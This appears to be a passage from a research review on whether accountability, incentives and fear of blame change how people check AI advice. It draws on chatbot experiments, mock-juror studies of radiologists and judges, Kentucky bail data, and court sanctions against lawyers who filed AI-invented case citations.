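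Shaw and Nave did not test payment and feedback separately, and the feedback may account for much of the effect. Someone who followed the chatbot to a wrong answer learned of the error immediately. She would soon have realized that the chatbot makes mistakes, because the numbers of answers imply that it was wrong on about half of the questions. Most tools at work are right far more often, and their errors come to light slowly if at all. An employer who wanted to reproduce the effect might have to plant errors in the tool's output and tell staff which ones they had missed, as *Check the box!* suggests.

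People also became more confident when they could use the chatbot. In the third experiment, their confidence in an answer averaged 82.2% with the chatbot and 77.5% without it, and did not differ significantly between right and wrong chatbot answers. Questioning such users may therefore be as unreliable as questioning the pilots who remembered cues that had never appeared.

Time pressure had the opposite effect to payment. Across Shaw and Nave's pooled experiments, when people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they normally rejected its answer and found the right one about 18% of the time. This rose to 37% with payment and feedback, and fell to 6% with a limit of thirty seconds per question. An organisation that introduces accountability but also raises the number of cases each employee must close could end up with less checking than before.

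*How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) describes an experiment that raised the stakes of an otherwise unimportant task. The pressure improved people's use of AI advice under some conditions and worsened it under others. Explanations of the advice sometimes reduced the harm but could also make reliance worse.

If people check more when they have something to gain, ordinary experiments may exaggerate how careless professionals are. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and gave them problems they had no stake in, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The four studies that found no automation bias all used experts on tasks that resembled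 their own work. The survey suggests that many participants in the other studies had no incentive to review the AI's advice properly.

That may well be part of the reason, but experts also know more, so they can spot errors that a crowd worker would miss no matter how much she cared. If the survey is right, it also supports the idea that accountability adds little for people who, like the pilots, already have good reason to care. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) treats over-reliance on AI as an organisational problem, with badly aligned incentives as a systemic source.

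### When the AI becomes a colleague

Participants in the puzzle and hiring experiments knew that the decision was theirs. Some firms now make this less clear by describing AI systems as employees. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,261 managers in finance and human resources. About 23% reported that their organisation listed AI agents (programs that can carry out tasks on their own) on charts of its staff or workflows.

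The researchers then gave managers twenty minutes to review up to five documents with planted errors. Finance managers received budgets and the others received job descriptions. Some read that they had used an AI tool to draft the documents. Others read that the drafts came from an employee who reported to them, either an AI called "ALEX-3" or a human called "Alex". The documents were identical across these three conditions. The analysis covered 813 managers.

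Across the whole sample, calling the AI an employee rather than a tool had no significant effect on any of the main outcomes. It did have effects among managers whose own organisations already listed AI agents on their organisation charts. In this group, managers who thought an AI employee had written the drafts scored about 7 points lower on a 100-point measure of review accuracy than those who thought they had used an AI tool, who averaged 44. The measure combines the share of errors a manager caught with the share of the manager's flags that were correct. The employee label also raised requests for a further review by 22 percentage points, from a base of 50%, even though an unnecessary request cost the manager money. When asked to divide responsibility for the documents, managers in the employee condition gave themselves about 9 percentage points less than those in the tool condition did,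 and gave the AI system about 8 points more.

The experiment changed a label and measured responsibility afterwards. Nobody told managers whether they would have to explain themselves, so it did not manipulate accountability. The label may have made managers feel less responsible and so take less care. But managers who had reviewed the documents badly may also have preferred to assign the blame elsewhere afterwards.

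This result appears only in a subgroup, which makes it harder to judge how far to trust it. Wiles and colleagues assigned the labels at random, but they could not randomly assign managers to firms. Firms with AI agents on their charts were larger, and their managers in the sample were more junior. The researchers found that firm size, industry and managers' own use of AI did not produce the same pattern. This makes the result somewhat more credible, though the firms may differ in ways that nobody measured.

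The small size of the subgroup is another weakness. If it included 23% of the 813 managers, each label had only about sixty of them. The evidence that the AI employee label worked differently in these firms is strongest for requests for further review, where chance alone would produce so large a difference less than 1% of the time. The evidence is weaker for review accuracy, where that figure is below 5%, and weakest for the manager's own share of responsibility, where it is below 10%. The researchers also examined many outcomes, including confidence, job insecurity and willingness to coach, which raises the risk of a chance finding.

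They registered their main outcomes in advance, which limits this problem. But the choice of subgroup matters just as much, and they balanced the groups by department, frequency of review and use of AI at work, not by whether a firm had AI on its organisation chart. The result is more credible because they have a reasonable theory of why the label should matter only where it is believable, and because describing the author as a human employee did not have the same effects. The figures come from a March 2026 draft marked "preliminary". The finding about requests for review is probably worth acting on cautiously, but the shift in responsibility should be tested in another experiment.

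The additional requests for review may have been sensible rather than buck-passing. The payment rule rewarded managers for asking if they had caught fewer than half of the errors, and penalised them if they had caught more. In the subgroup, the AI employee label made managers' decisions about when to ask fit this rule better, by about 17 percentage points. These managers had done a worse job, so they were right to want help. But when asking cost nothing, about 98% of managers who thought they had used a tool requested another reviewer. If a firm lets everyone pass work on for free, each reviewer may have a reason to leave the checking to the next.

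Even managers with an ordinary AI tool did not keep all the responsibility. In firms without AI agents on their organisation charts, they assigned 62% to themselves, 21% to their team, 12% to the AI and 4% to the firm's leaders. The AI's share is a problem because a firm cannot discipline a program. One manager whom the researchers interviewed said of the AI's mistakes that "it's not on you as a human, it's on the technology". Wiles and colleagues recommend pairing each AI agent with a named person who answers for its work. Their experiment did not test this, but it would be easy to try.

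### Answering to an outsider

In *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla (2023) studied accountability indirectly by comparing two kinds of business decision. Managers expect outsiders to question the figures in a company's accounts, while decisions to buy or sell usually stay inside the firm. Participants estimated the value of a house, received another estimate from either an algorithm or a human estate agent, and then gave a final figure. Some were deciding whether to sell the house, and others were reporting its value on a business loan application, which the researchers treat as the more accountable situation.

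They measured reliance by "weight of advice", which is

(final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (adviser's estimate − first estimate).

Someone who first estimates $300,000, receives advice of $400,000 and settles on $350,000 has a weight of advice of 0.5. Ignoring the advice gives a score of 0, and adopting it completely gives 1.

When participants did not know how accurate the adviser was, they relied on the algorithm more for the loan application than for the sale. Aghazadeh and colleagues think people preferred the algorithm because it looked objective. In a further experiment with the loan application, participants favoured the algorithm over the human more when told to aim for objectivity than when told to aim for accuracy. Learning that the adviser was highly but not perfectly accurate made people rely more on the human in both situations. It also made them rely more on the algorithm for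 the sale, but had less effect on their reliance on it for the loan application, perhaps because they expected to have to defend the algorithm's mistakes.

Accountability made people rely more on the algorithm or made them more sensitive to its flaws, depending on what they knew. This fits Tetlock's finding that accountable people attend to what their audience will accept. The result is not evidence about over-reliance, because a high weight of advice is appropriate if the advice is good. The two situations also differed in more than accountability, since a loan applicant has a lender to persuade.

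A trial now under way varies accountability more directly. In *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, Dharanikota and Ilango (2026) plan to have about 400 people forecast product demand. One group will work without AI, and four will receive an AI forecast. Those four differ in what they read about the tool's development and reliability, and in whether the participant or an outside analytics team that monitors and corrects the tool is responsible for its errors. A second experiment of the same size will examine three parts of accountability separately: who bears the blame, whether anyone monitors performance, and whether users can challenge the AI's output. The trial is due to finish in December 2027.

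The study's main outcome is weight of advice, which falls whether people reject bad forecasts or good ones. The error in their final forecasts, a secondary outcome, will be a better measure of whether accountability helps. Being responsible for errors is closer to bearing blame than to having to explain one's reasoning. The monitoring condition may come nearest to process accountability, but only if participants expect someone to review how they worked as well as their scores.

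### What carries over from the cockpit

The student experiments found that people check more when they expect to answer for their accuracy. A personal stake in accuracy still seems to help with today's AI systems, since it made people better at rejecting a chatbot's wrong answers, at least when they also had feedback. It is much less certain that having to explain oneself helps. The hiring experiment is the only completed one here that told people they would have to do so, and it found no clear benefit, but it was too small to rule one out. There is also no good evidence yet that making people feel responsible is enough.

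Accountability directs people's effort towards whatever they expect to be asked about. This finding probably applies to today's AI systems too, because it does not depend on the technology and the house valuations are consistent with it. An employer who asks staff to justify their use of AI should therefore expect them to put their effort into the justification.

Advice that the user hasn't checked is easier to justify when it comes from a chatbot than from a cockpit alarm, because the chatbot will usually give fluent reasons on request. A pilot who followed a false warning had to find his own reasons, and while looking he might have noticed the instrument that contradicted it. None of these experiments tested what happens when users can ask the system for its reasons, but a supervisor can probably learn less from a written justification than before. It would be better to ask for something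 the user could get only by checking, such as a figure from the original invoice.

The experiments were also brief, whereas people at work may use the same tool every day for years. The social psychologist Nicolas Spatola reports that in his research, systems that gave direct answers led to greater reliance over time, and people who had come to rely on them were worse at noticing even obvious errors. Spatola (2026) argues in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that a person can remain formally responsible after losing the ability to judge the output. If so, an employer who introduces accountability after staff have used a reliable system for a year may find that they want to catch its errors but can't. Spatola recommends that public bodies test whether users still detect failures after repeated exposure to a system, which would reveal the problem before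 anyone is held accountable for a missed error.

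## When does fear of blame make people follow the machine?

People who expect questions about a decision may prepare by checking the evidence, or they may choose whatever will be easiest to defend if things go wrong, even if another option looks better for the patient or the public. The second approach is called defensive decision-making. Its best-known form is defensive medicine, in which doctors order tests mainly to protect themselves from lawsuits. If a tool's recommendation is on record, agreeing with it may be the easiest choice to defend.

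The legal scholar Harry Surden imagines a judge who releases a defendant despite a high automated risk score. If the defendant then commits a crime, critics can point to the score the judge overrode, whereas a judge who follows the software can cite the score in her defence. Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024) quote this scenario in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers* and mention a school therapist who told The New Yorker that, because of potential liability, he would be unlikely to contradict software that rated a student as possibly suicidal. In *Generative artificial intelligence in medicine*, a survey of British general practitioners, one feared that a patient would sue him for "not doing a million tests that ChatGPT suggested".

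McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) model this idea formally in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*. In their model, a recommendation changes what the decision-maker believes about the case and also makes any other choice less attractive to her. She therefore follows recommendations too often, and would do so even if she knew exactly how accurate the tool was. If she looks at all the evidence, concludes that the tool is wrong and follows it anyway, she is over-relying on it without automation bias, and training her to check more carefully won't help.

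Whether she is right to fear blame depends on how other people would judge her. Several research teams have studied this by asking members of the public to judge invented cases.

### A radiologist before mock jurors

In an experiment published in 2025, Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues asked 1,334 people to act as jurors in a lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed something on a scan. For 652 of them, it was bleeding in the brain that left the patient with permanent brain damage, and for the other 682, it was lung cancer and the patient died. Participants decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care, and the researchers counted "no" as siding with the patient.

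The radiologist's mistake was the same throughout each case, and only the information about AI varied. Some participants also learned an error rate. If the AI had missed the finding too, they read that 1% of the scans it cleared were really abnormal (its false omission rate). If the AI had flagged the finding, they read that 50% of its flags were false alarms (its false discovery rate). The table gives the percentage who sided with the patient, according to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*

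| What participants read | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, with error rate | 34% | 56.4% |
| AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI flagged it, with error rate | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Overriding a correct alert worsened the radiologist's result by about 17 percentage points in the bleed case and 14 in the cancer case. Agreeing with an AI that was wrong gave little or no protection. The results differed only slightly from those with no AI, and the differences could easily be due to chance.

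This asymmetry affects which errors defensive users make. A radiologist who fears a lawsuit has a reason to act on alerts that she believes are false, which leads to commission errors. She has no similar reason to ignore a bleed she thinks she sees just because the software has not flagged it. Ordering another scan is still the safest choice, so omission errors probably have other causes.

Giving participants the AI's error rates helped the radiologist, though less clearly in the cancer case, where each group had only about 136 people and chance could explain the drops of 6 and 7 points. In the bleed case, hearing about false alarms removed the penalty for overriding the AI. Bernstein explains in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* that people often fall into "thinking that AI is magic and gets everything perfect". That would explain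 why a figure of 50% made the alert less damning. But an alert that is right half the time is still a very good reason to look again, and participants didn't hear that argument, which a patient's lawyer would surely make.

It may be reasonable to judge the radiologist more harshly after a correct alert. The alert suggests that the bleed was detectable, and someone who dismisses a warning has arguably done worse than someone who never had one. But jurors see a biased selection of alerts. Patients don't sue when the radiologist rightly dismisses a false alarm, so a jury may never learn that she has done so a hundred times.

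### Reading the scan before the alert

If jurors penalise disagreement with the machine, a radiologist might still protect herself by showing that she reached her opinion properly. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports a follow-up in which the same group tested this with 282 people. The case involved a 50-year-old who came to an emergency department with signs of a stroke. The AI correctly flagged the brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist saw no bleeding. The patient then received a drug that makes bleeding worse and suffered permanent brain damage.

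Half of the participants read that the radiologist had looked at the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. Of these 142 people, 106 (about 75%) decided that he had failed in his duty of care. The others read that he had interpreted the scan once without the AI and again with it, and had reached the same wrong conclusion both times. Of these 140 people, 74 (53%) found against him, close to the 56% in the earlier experiment when there was no AI.

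The outcome and the radiologist's final opinion were identical across conditions, so participants were responding to how he had reached that opinion. This is encouraging for process accountability, because users can make disagreeing with the machine easier to defend by following a process that might also improve their judgement. The study doesn't show which part of the process led participants to judge him more favourably. The radiologist who read the scan before the alert had formed an independent opinion, but he had also looked twice, and two readings after the alert might have had the same effect.

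It is also unclear how much a first reading helps patients. It should make the radiologist less likely to be swayed by a false alarm. But Tetlock's experiments found that people tend to defend positions they have committed to, so a radiologist who has already written "no bleed" may be slower to accept a correct alert. Reading everything twice also takes time. Bernstein said in the American Journal of Managed Care (AJMC) article *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026) that each practice would have to weigh efficiency against legal risk. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) points out that nobody yet knows whether a first reading protects the radiologist when the AI also misses the finding.

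### When is it worth overriding an alert?

An invented example shows how strong the pressure to agree could be. Suppose that a missed finding costs the doctor 100 if a jury blames her, that juries blame her 72.9% of the time, and that an unneeded follow-up scan costs her 1 in time and trouble. She thinks the alert has a probability *p* of being right. Overriding it costs her *p* × 0.729 × 100 on average, and following it costs (1 − *p*) × 1. A doctor who considers only her own costs will override the alert if

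72.9*p* < 1 − *p*, which means *p* < 1/73.9, or about 1.4%.

She follows the alert even if she is 98% sure it is wrong. The next table shows the same calculation with other rates of blame from the brain bleed experiments.

| Situation | Rate of blame | Overriding pays if the alert's chance of being right is below |
|---|---|---|
| AI flagged the bleed | 72.9% | 1.35% |
| No AI | 56.3% | 1.75% |
| Radiologist also read the scan before the alert | 52.9% | 1.86% |
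| Jurors know that half of the flags are false | 48.8% | 2.01% |

On these assumptions, the extra blame for contradicting an AI changes the doctor's decision only if she puts the chance of a bleed between 1.35% and 1.75%. Most of the pressure to scan comes from the assumption that a miss is a hundred times as bad for her as an unneeded scan, which would make her cautious even without the software. The software can still lead to more unneeded scans, because each false alarm raises a possibility she might not otherwise have considered and leaves a record that she knew of it.

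A larger penalty makes agreeing with the alert more attractive. If the penalty for blame were 1,000 instead of 100, the doctor would override an alert only if its chance of being right were below about 0.14%. In the earlier calculation, a larger penalty gave users more reason to check. Here it can give the doctor less reason, because a check is useful to her only if it could change what she does.

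Suppose half of the alerts are right, and a careful look correctly clears 95% of scans without a bleed but wrongly clears 5% of scans with one. If she looks and sees nothing, there is still a 5% chance of a bleed, well above her threshold of 1.4%. She will therefore order the follow-up whatever she sees, so she has no selfish reason to look. Fear of blame should encourage checking more reliably where wrongly following the tool would hurt the user about as much as wrongly overriding it.

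Following the alert may still be right. Suppose a missed bleed does 3,000 units of harm across everyone affected, and an unneeded scan does 10. Overriding the alert is then best only if the chance of a bleed is below 0.3%, so a doctor who overrides whenever it is below 1.4% is not cautious enough. If a missed bleed does only 300 units of harm, overriding is best below 3.2%, and the same doctor orders some scans that do more harm than good. Baird worries about the second case. In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, he says that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI, and that patients suffer anxiety, discomfort and further tests as a result.

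### Cancer doctors and a judge

Earlier research on treatment decisions also found that people judge a doctor more harshly for rejecting an AI's advice. For *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) recruited a representative sample of about 2,000 American adults, of whom 1,356 remained after comprehension checks. Participants read about a doctor choosing a chemotherapy dose for a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose or one five times as large, and the doctor accepted or rejected the advice. In every version, the treatment harmed the patient. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision.

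In 2023, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,202 Americans (*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, 2026). Higher ratings in the table mean participants found the decision more reasonable.

| AI's advice | Doctor's response | Treatment given | 2020 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | Accepted | Standard | 5.77 | 5.45 |
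| Standard dose | Rejected | Non-standard | 3.87 | 4.74 |
| Non-standard dose | Accepted | Non-standard | 5.09 | 5.16 |
| Non-standard dose | Rejected | Standard | 4.55 | 5.03 |

A doctor who rejected advice to give the standard dose scored lowest, but he had also departed from ordinary medical practice. Comparing doctors who gave the same treatment is fairer. In 2020, a doctor who gave the standard dose scored 1.22 points higher if the AI had recommended it than if he had overruled the AI, and the difference was the same for the non-standard dose. In 2023, both differences were 0.42 points, so the AI's support still counted in the doctor's favour, but only about a third as much. Attitudes to AI may have changed between the surveys, or the samples may have differed.

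When the AI recommended the unusual dose, the doctor could follow either the AI or ordinary practice, but not both. Participants in 2020 slightly preferred the doctor who followed the AI, while those in 2023 judged both choices about equally reasonable. Fear of blame therefore gives doctors a clear reason to follow AI advice that matches ordinary practice, but little reason to follow it when it doesn't.

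Tacconelli and colleagues also surveyed 248 German physicians, because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. These physicians were more lenient overall, but they too rated a doctor lower for rejecting standard advice than for accepting it (5.31 compared with 6.03). A lay belief that AI is magic therefore probably does not fully explain the penalty. However, the physicians worked at academic hospitals and may not resemble the specialists who testify in court.

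The results for judges are different. Ozer and colleagues gave about 2,800 Americans a story much like Surden's, in which a judge grants probation to a repeat drunk driver who then kills a pedestrian in another crash. In some versions the judge decided alone, and in others an algorithm, a probation officer or both had recommended probation or prison. Participants rated how much they blamed the judge, and the researchers rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1.

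Agreeing with the algorithm raised blame for the judge by about 0.09 compared with deciding alone, while overruling it raised blame by about 0.06. The two increases did not differ significantly from each other, or from the effects of a probation officer's advice. In a second experiment, with 1,423 people, neither agreeing nor disagreeing had a significant effect on blame.

Neither the judge nor the radiologist was significantly protected by agreeing with a tool that turned out to be wrong, so the findings on protection are compatible. Tobia and colleagues couldn't test this because they had no condition without AI. The findings conflict on the effect of contradicting the AI, which clearly counted against doctors but was no worse for the judge than agreeing.

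One possible reason is that a bleed is already on the scan when the radiologist looks at it, so a correct alert suggests he could have seen it. Nobody can see a future car crash in a case file, so people may find it easier to forgive a judge for doubting a forecast. People may also expect doctors to follow their hospital's normal practice, which can include its software, but expect judges to make up their own minds.

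The second experiment on judges offers some support for the idea about making up one's own mind. When the judge had agreed with the algorithm, participants blamed him more if they thought he should have relied more on his own judgement, though Ozer and colleagues warn that this part of the analysis is not very robust. They also found that when the judge overruled the algorithm, the participants who trusted experts most blamed him about 33% more than those who trusted experts least. The blame a judge risks for a given decision could therefore depend on who evaluates it.

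All of this evidence comes from people who read a short scenario, usually alone and online. Real jurors hear witnesses, including experts for both sides, and have to persuade one another. Most malpractice claims settle before trial. Tobia and colleagues reasonably reply that the expected verdict influences the settlement, but a jury's verdict after deliberation may differ from the average of the jurors' first impressions.

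These experiments also begin after the harm has happened, so they can't show how likely a doctor is to face a claim. In the calculation about overriding alerts, if only one missed bleed in ten led to a claim, the threshold would rise from 1.4% to about 12%, and the doctor could follow her own judgement much more often. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, reports that few established precedents exist on how AI changes malpractice liability in fields like radiology, so there are few real cases to compare with the experiments.

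### Do people really follow the machine out of fear?

People may also misjudge how others would blame them, so we should look at what they do. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023), six radiologists, also co-authors of the paper, read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions at least a month apart. They believed they were testing several AI programs, but the researchers had made up the AI's results and made 12 of the 90 wrong. In one session the radiologists thought the results would stay in the patient's file, and in another they thought the results would not be saved. The researchers excluded one radiologist from the analysis because he or she had doubted the cover story.

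| Radiologists' errors on the X-rays that the AI got wrong | No AI | AI result not saved | AI result kept on file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unneeded follow-up after a false alarm | 51.4% | 80.5% | 86.0% |
| Missed cancer after a wrong all-clear | 2.7% | 26.7% | 33.0% |

Keeping the AI's result on file significantly increased unneeded follow-ups, while the increase in missed cancers could be due to chance. One would expect this pattern if fear of blame mainly makes people act on alerts, but the evidence is limited. Five radiologists each saw eight false alarms, so the difference between 80.5% and 86.0% is about two readings out of forty.

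The wrong advice had a much larger effect than the record. Radiologists made far more errors with the AI even when they thought nobody would save its results, so most of their over-reliance probably had little to do with how disagreement would look later. The record might matter more in a hospital, where lawyers could find it. In another session, the AI's results stayed on file but a box marked each suspicious area, and missed cancers fell from 33.0% to 20.7%. This session always came last, so practice may have helped.

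In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) studied real bail decisions by Kentucky judges between 2011 and 2013. The judges already had an algorithm's prediction of whether each defendant would miss court or be rearrested. In June 2011 the state added a recommendation not to demand money bail, a payment for release from jail, if the predicted risk was low or moderate. It did not change how the risk was calculated. For defendants near the line between moderate and high risk, the recommendation made lenient decisions 30–40% more common.

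Albright's explanation is that judges who follow a recommendation expect its designers to take some of the blame if the defendant commits a crime. Her estimate of the effect's size is fairly convincing because it accounts for some judges having ignored the predictions before the new policy required judges to consider them. The motive is less certain. They may instead have followed the recommendation because it indicated what the state wanted, or because it saved effort.

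If Albright is right, Kentucky's judges expected a protection from blame that participants in Ozer and colleagues' experiments did not give. Perhaps the judges misjudged the public, or perhaps they cared more about what newspapers and colleagues would say than about the public. Fear of blame makes a judge harsher in Surden's scenario, but it seems to have made judges more lenient in Kentucky. The safe choice depends on what the tool recommends, so officials who move the line between moderate and high risk also change which decision feels safe.

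Organisations could reduce this pressure by showing users a prediction without a recommendation, as Kentucky did before 2011. McLaughlin and Spiess propose algorithms that strategically withhold some recommendations, and show that this can improve decisions. Deleting the AI's output afterwards might also make users more willing to disagree with it, but would destroy the evidence a reviewer needs to tell whether they checked it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, recommends instead that clinicians record a reason for accepting or rejecting the advice, other than that the system gave it. If a hospital required this for both choices, a doctor who agreed with the AI would have to explain as much as one who disagreed.

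## Have penalties for professionals reduced careless use of AI?

Lawyers are the clearest real-world test of whether penalties make people check what an AI tells them. Chatbots sometimes invent court cases, with names, dates and quotations, and some lawyers have cited these "hallucinated" cases in court. A lawyer is personally responsible for what she files. She can usually look up a case to see whether it exists, and her opponent has a strong reason to do the same. Fear of blame can lead a doctor to act on a false alert, but it gives a lawyer no reason to keep a fake case, because nobody would criticise her for deleting it. If penalties don't make lawyers more careful, they will probably do no better in jobs where errors are harder to spot.

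### From a fine to suspension

The first famous penalty came in June 2023, when Judge P. Kevin Castel fined two New York lawyers and their firm $5,000 jointly. The lawyers had used ChatGPT to research a passenger's injury claim against the airline Avianca, and their brief cited at least six invented decisions. When the judge and the airline's lawyers questioned the citations, the two lawyers stood by them and filed copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also made up. Castel also made them write to their client and to each judge whom ChatGPT had named as the author of a fake opinion. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin notes in his database of such rulings, *AI Hallucination Cases*, that Castel punished them partly for "doubling down". The *Mata v Avianca sanctions order* (2023) limited the penalty to what would deter them and others in their position. The programmer Simon Willison (2025)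 recalls hoping that the publicity would "inoculate" lawyers against the mistake, but he now calls that assumption naive.

The leading English case is *Ayinde*, a claim against the London borough of Haringey. New Law Journal's *Judge highlights perils of fake cases* (2025) reports that the claimant's lawyers cited five fictitious cases and then called them "minor citation errors". The judge could not determine whether AI had produced them, but he ordered the lawyers to pay costs they had caused the other side and referred them to their regulators. In June 2025 two High Court judges considered *Ayinde* alongside another case involving fictitious citations. They decided against contempt proceedings, which can lead to prison. But New Law Journal's *Hazards of gen AI & fictitious cases* (2025) reports that they told law firm partners and heads of chambers (the offices that barristers share) to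 take "practical and effective measures" to ensure everyone understood their duties. The judges added that courts would ask about this in future cases.

A senior crown prosecutor still cited an invented case after the warning. In November 2026 two High Court judges described her explanation as "unsatisfactory". She had apparently taken the case from an AI answer to an internet search, according to a Guardian report quoted in the blog post *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026).

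Some penalties in 2026 have been much heavier than Castel's fine. In June a US federal appeals court suspended a lawyer for six months, and the immigration appeals board then barred him from its courts for the same period (Mullane, 2026, *Matter of Mike Singh Sethi*). In July a Canadian tribunal temporarily suspended a lawyer (Mach, 2026, *Law Society Tribunal temporarily suspends lawyer’s license after finding she lied*). In September a British tribunal banned a foreign lawyer who had repeatedly failed to verify AI-assisted submissions (Dino, 2026, *UK tribunal bans foreign lawyer over AI-generated false case citations*).

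The Supreme Court of Ohio suspended a Cleveland lawyer indefinitely on 24 November. A federal court had asked her for copies of four cases, and she filed 1,395 pages of case law that did not include them, according to Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026). She did not admit using AI until the judge questioned her. She had also neglected other clients, so the suspension does not show what penalty she would have received for the invented citations alone.

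The American, Canadian and Ohio suspensions all punished dishonesty as well as carelessness. *After the Hallucination*, Legalytics's review of 100 recent cases, suggests that what lawyers do once an error comes to light may decide whether they are warned or suspended. This gives lawyers a good reason to own up quickly but less reason to check before filing, because a careless lawyer who plans to apologise if caught can expect a fairly mild penalty.

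Courts could punish the original carelessness more heavily, but in *Reasonable or Overreach?*, Artigliere, a retired judge, and Hamilton, a law professor, question whether harsh sanctions are justified (2025). They want courts to distinguish recklessness from honest mistakes, and argue that invented citations typically do little substantive harm. That may be true of the verdict, since someone usually notices before the court relies on the invented case, but the opponent and the judge's staff still have to spend time looking for it.

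### Who pays within a firm

Courts increasingly penalise the lawyer who signed the filing, according to the legal writer Bryan Garner. In *Wadsworth v. Walmart*, a Wyoming case from February 2025, one lawyer had asked his firm's own AI platform to add case law to a draft, and eight of the nine cases cited did not exist. The judge fined him $3,000 and removed him from the case. The judge also fined two colleagues $1,000 each; both had signed the documents, apparently without having received them to review, as Vaquill, a legal AI company, recounts. A Massachusetts judge later refused to let one of the two appear in another case because of the Wyoming sanction, according to AEI's *A Ceaseless Struggle*.

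Lawyers who sign a brief containing AI errors aren't always fined. In Delaware in November 2026, a magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken professional conduct rules but sanctioned only two of them. The third, the local counsel, had received the brief at the last minute but still took responsibility for its errors (Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*).

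Courts penalize firms less consistently than individual lawyers. Judge Castel held the firm in the Avianca case jointly responsible because he found no exceptional reason to excuse it. In January 2026, a Pennsylvania judge instead ordered one lawyer to pay $4,000 to a legal charity and another to share his firm's new AI policy with a local lawyers' group, as a "lesson" to others (Bloomberg Law's *Two More Lawyers Punished for AI Misuse, Including $4,000 Fine* (2026)).

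None of these courts penalised the developer of a general AI tool. The American rule on improper filings, Rule 11, covers lawyers, firms and the parties to a case, and a developer is normally none of these. Yet developers affect the risk. Riana Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, examined 114 American cases involving lawyers up to October 2025. Only 34 identified the tool, which was ChatGPT in 18 and a product of the legal publisher Westlaw in six. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites an evaluation in which specialist legal tools, some sold as "hallucination-free", hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries. According to beSpacific's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026), Charlotin has found that most of the main vendors overclaimed about hallucination and later backtracked, at least implicitly. A lawyer who believed such a claim was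 still careless, but the vendor had given her a reason to think that checking was unnecessary.

### What the number of cases can show

Charlotin's database contained 2,334 cases in late November 2026. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that the number of cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin had found 117 so far in the fourth.

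Most people in the database are laypeople representing themselves, so no professional body can suspend them. The barrister Matthew Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) attributes 64% of its 100 confirmed and suspected incidents to people representing themselves and 18% to lawyers. In Charlotin's data, American rulings involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to about 10 October, according to Vaquill's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026). The quarterly totals don't separate lawyers from everyone else, so they don't show whether lawyers contributed to this year's fall.

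It is tempting to conclude from the rise since 2024 that penalties have failed. But the number of recorded cases is the product of four things:

The number of filings in the database that cite an invented case equals the number of AI-assisted filings, multiplied by the share of drafts that contain an invented case, the share of those that the filer fails to correct, and the share of the remaining errors that end up in the database.

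Penalties are meant to reduce the third, which measures carelessness. In the invented example below, carelessness halves but the number of recorded cases quadruples.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted filings | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| Drafts with an invented case | 10% | 10% |
| Of those, filers who fail to correct it | 20% | 10% |
| Remaining errors that end up in the database | 20% | 40% |
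| Recorded cases | 40 | 160 |

Use of AI has grown. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates (law students working at firms) used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Detection has probably improved too, because judges and opponents now know what to look for, free checking tools exist, and people send Charlotin cases he might otherwise have missed.

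Nobody knows how many court filings used AI. The nearest estimate, from *The New Pro Se* (2026), covers people who filed complaints in American federal courts without a lawyer. After generative AI arrived, an estimated 13.9% of the complaints they wrote without a standard form showed signs of AI drafting. There is no such figure for lawyers.

This year's fall is just as hard to interpret. Charlotin mainly credits better AI, which would reduce invented cases in drafts even if lawyers checked no more than before. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) gives some reason to doubt this explanation. Liu and colleagues sent 92 legal drafting requests to eight generations of ChatGPT. The share of citations that were invented or mismatched fell from around 25% with early models to 1.23% with a mid-2024 model, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1 in late 2025. Newer models also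 cited more cases per document, and more obscure ones. But the study included no models from 2026, so Charlotin could still be right about this year.

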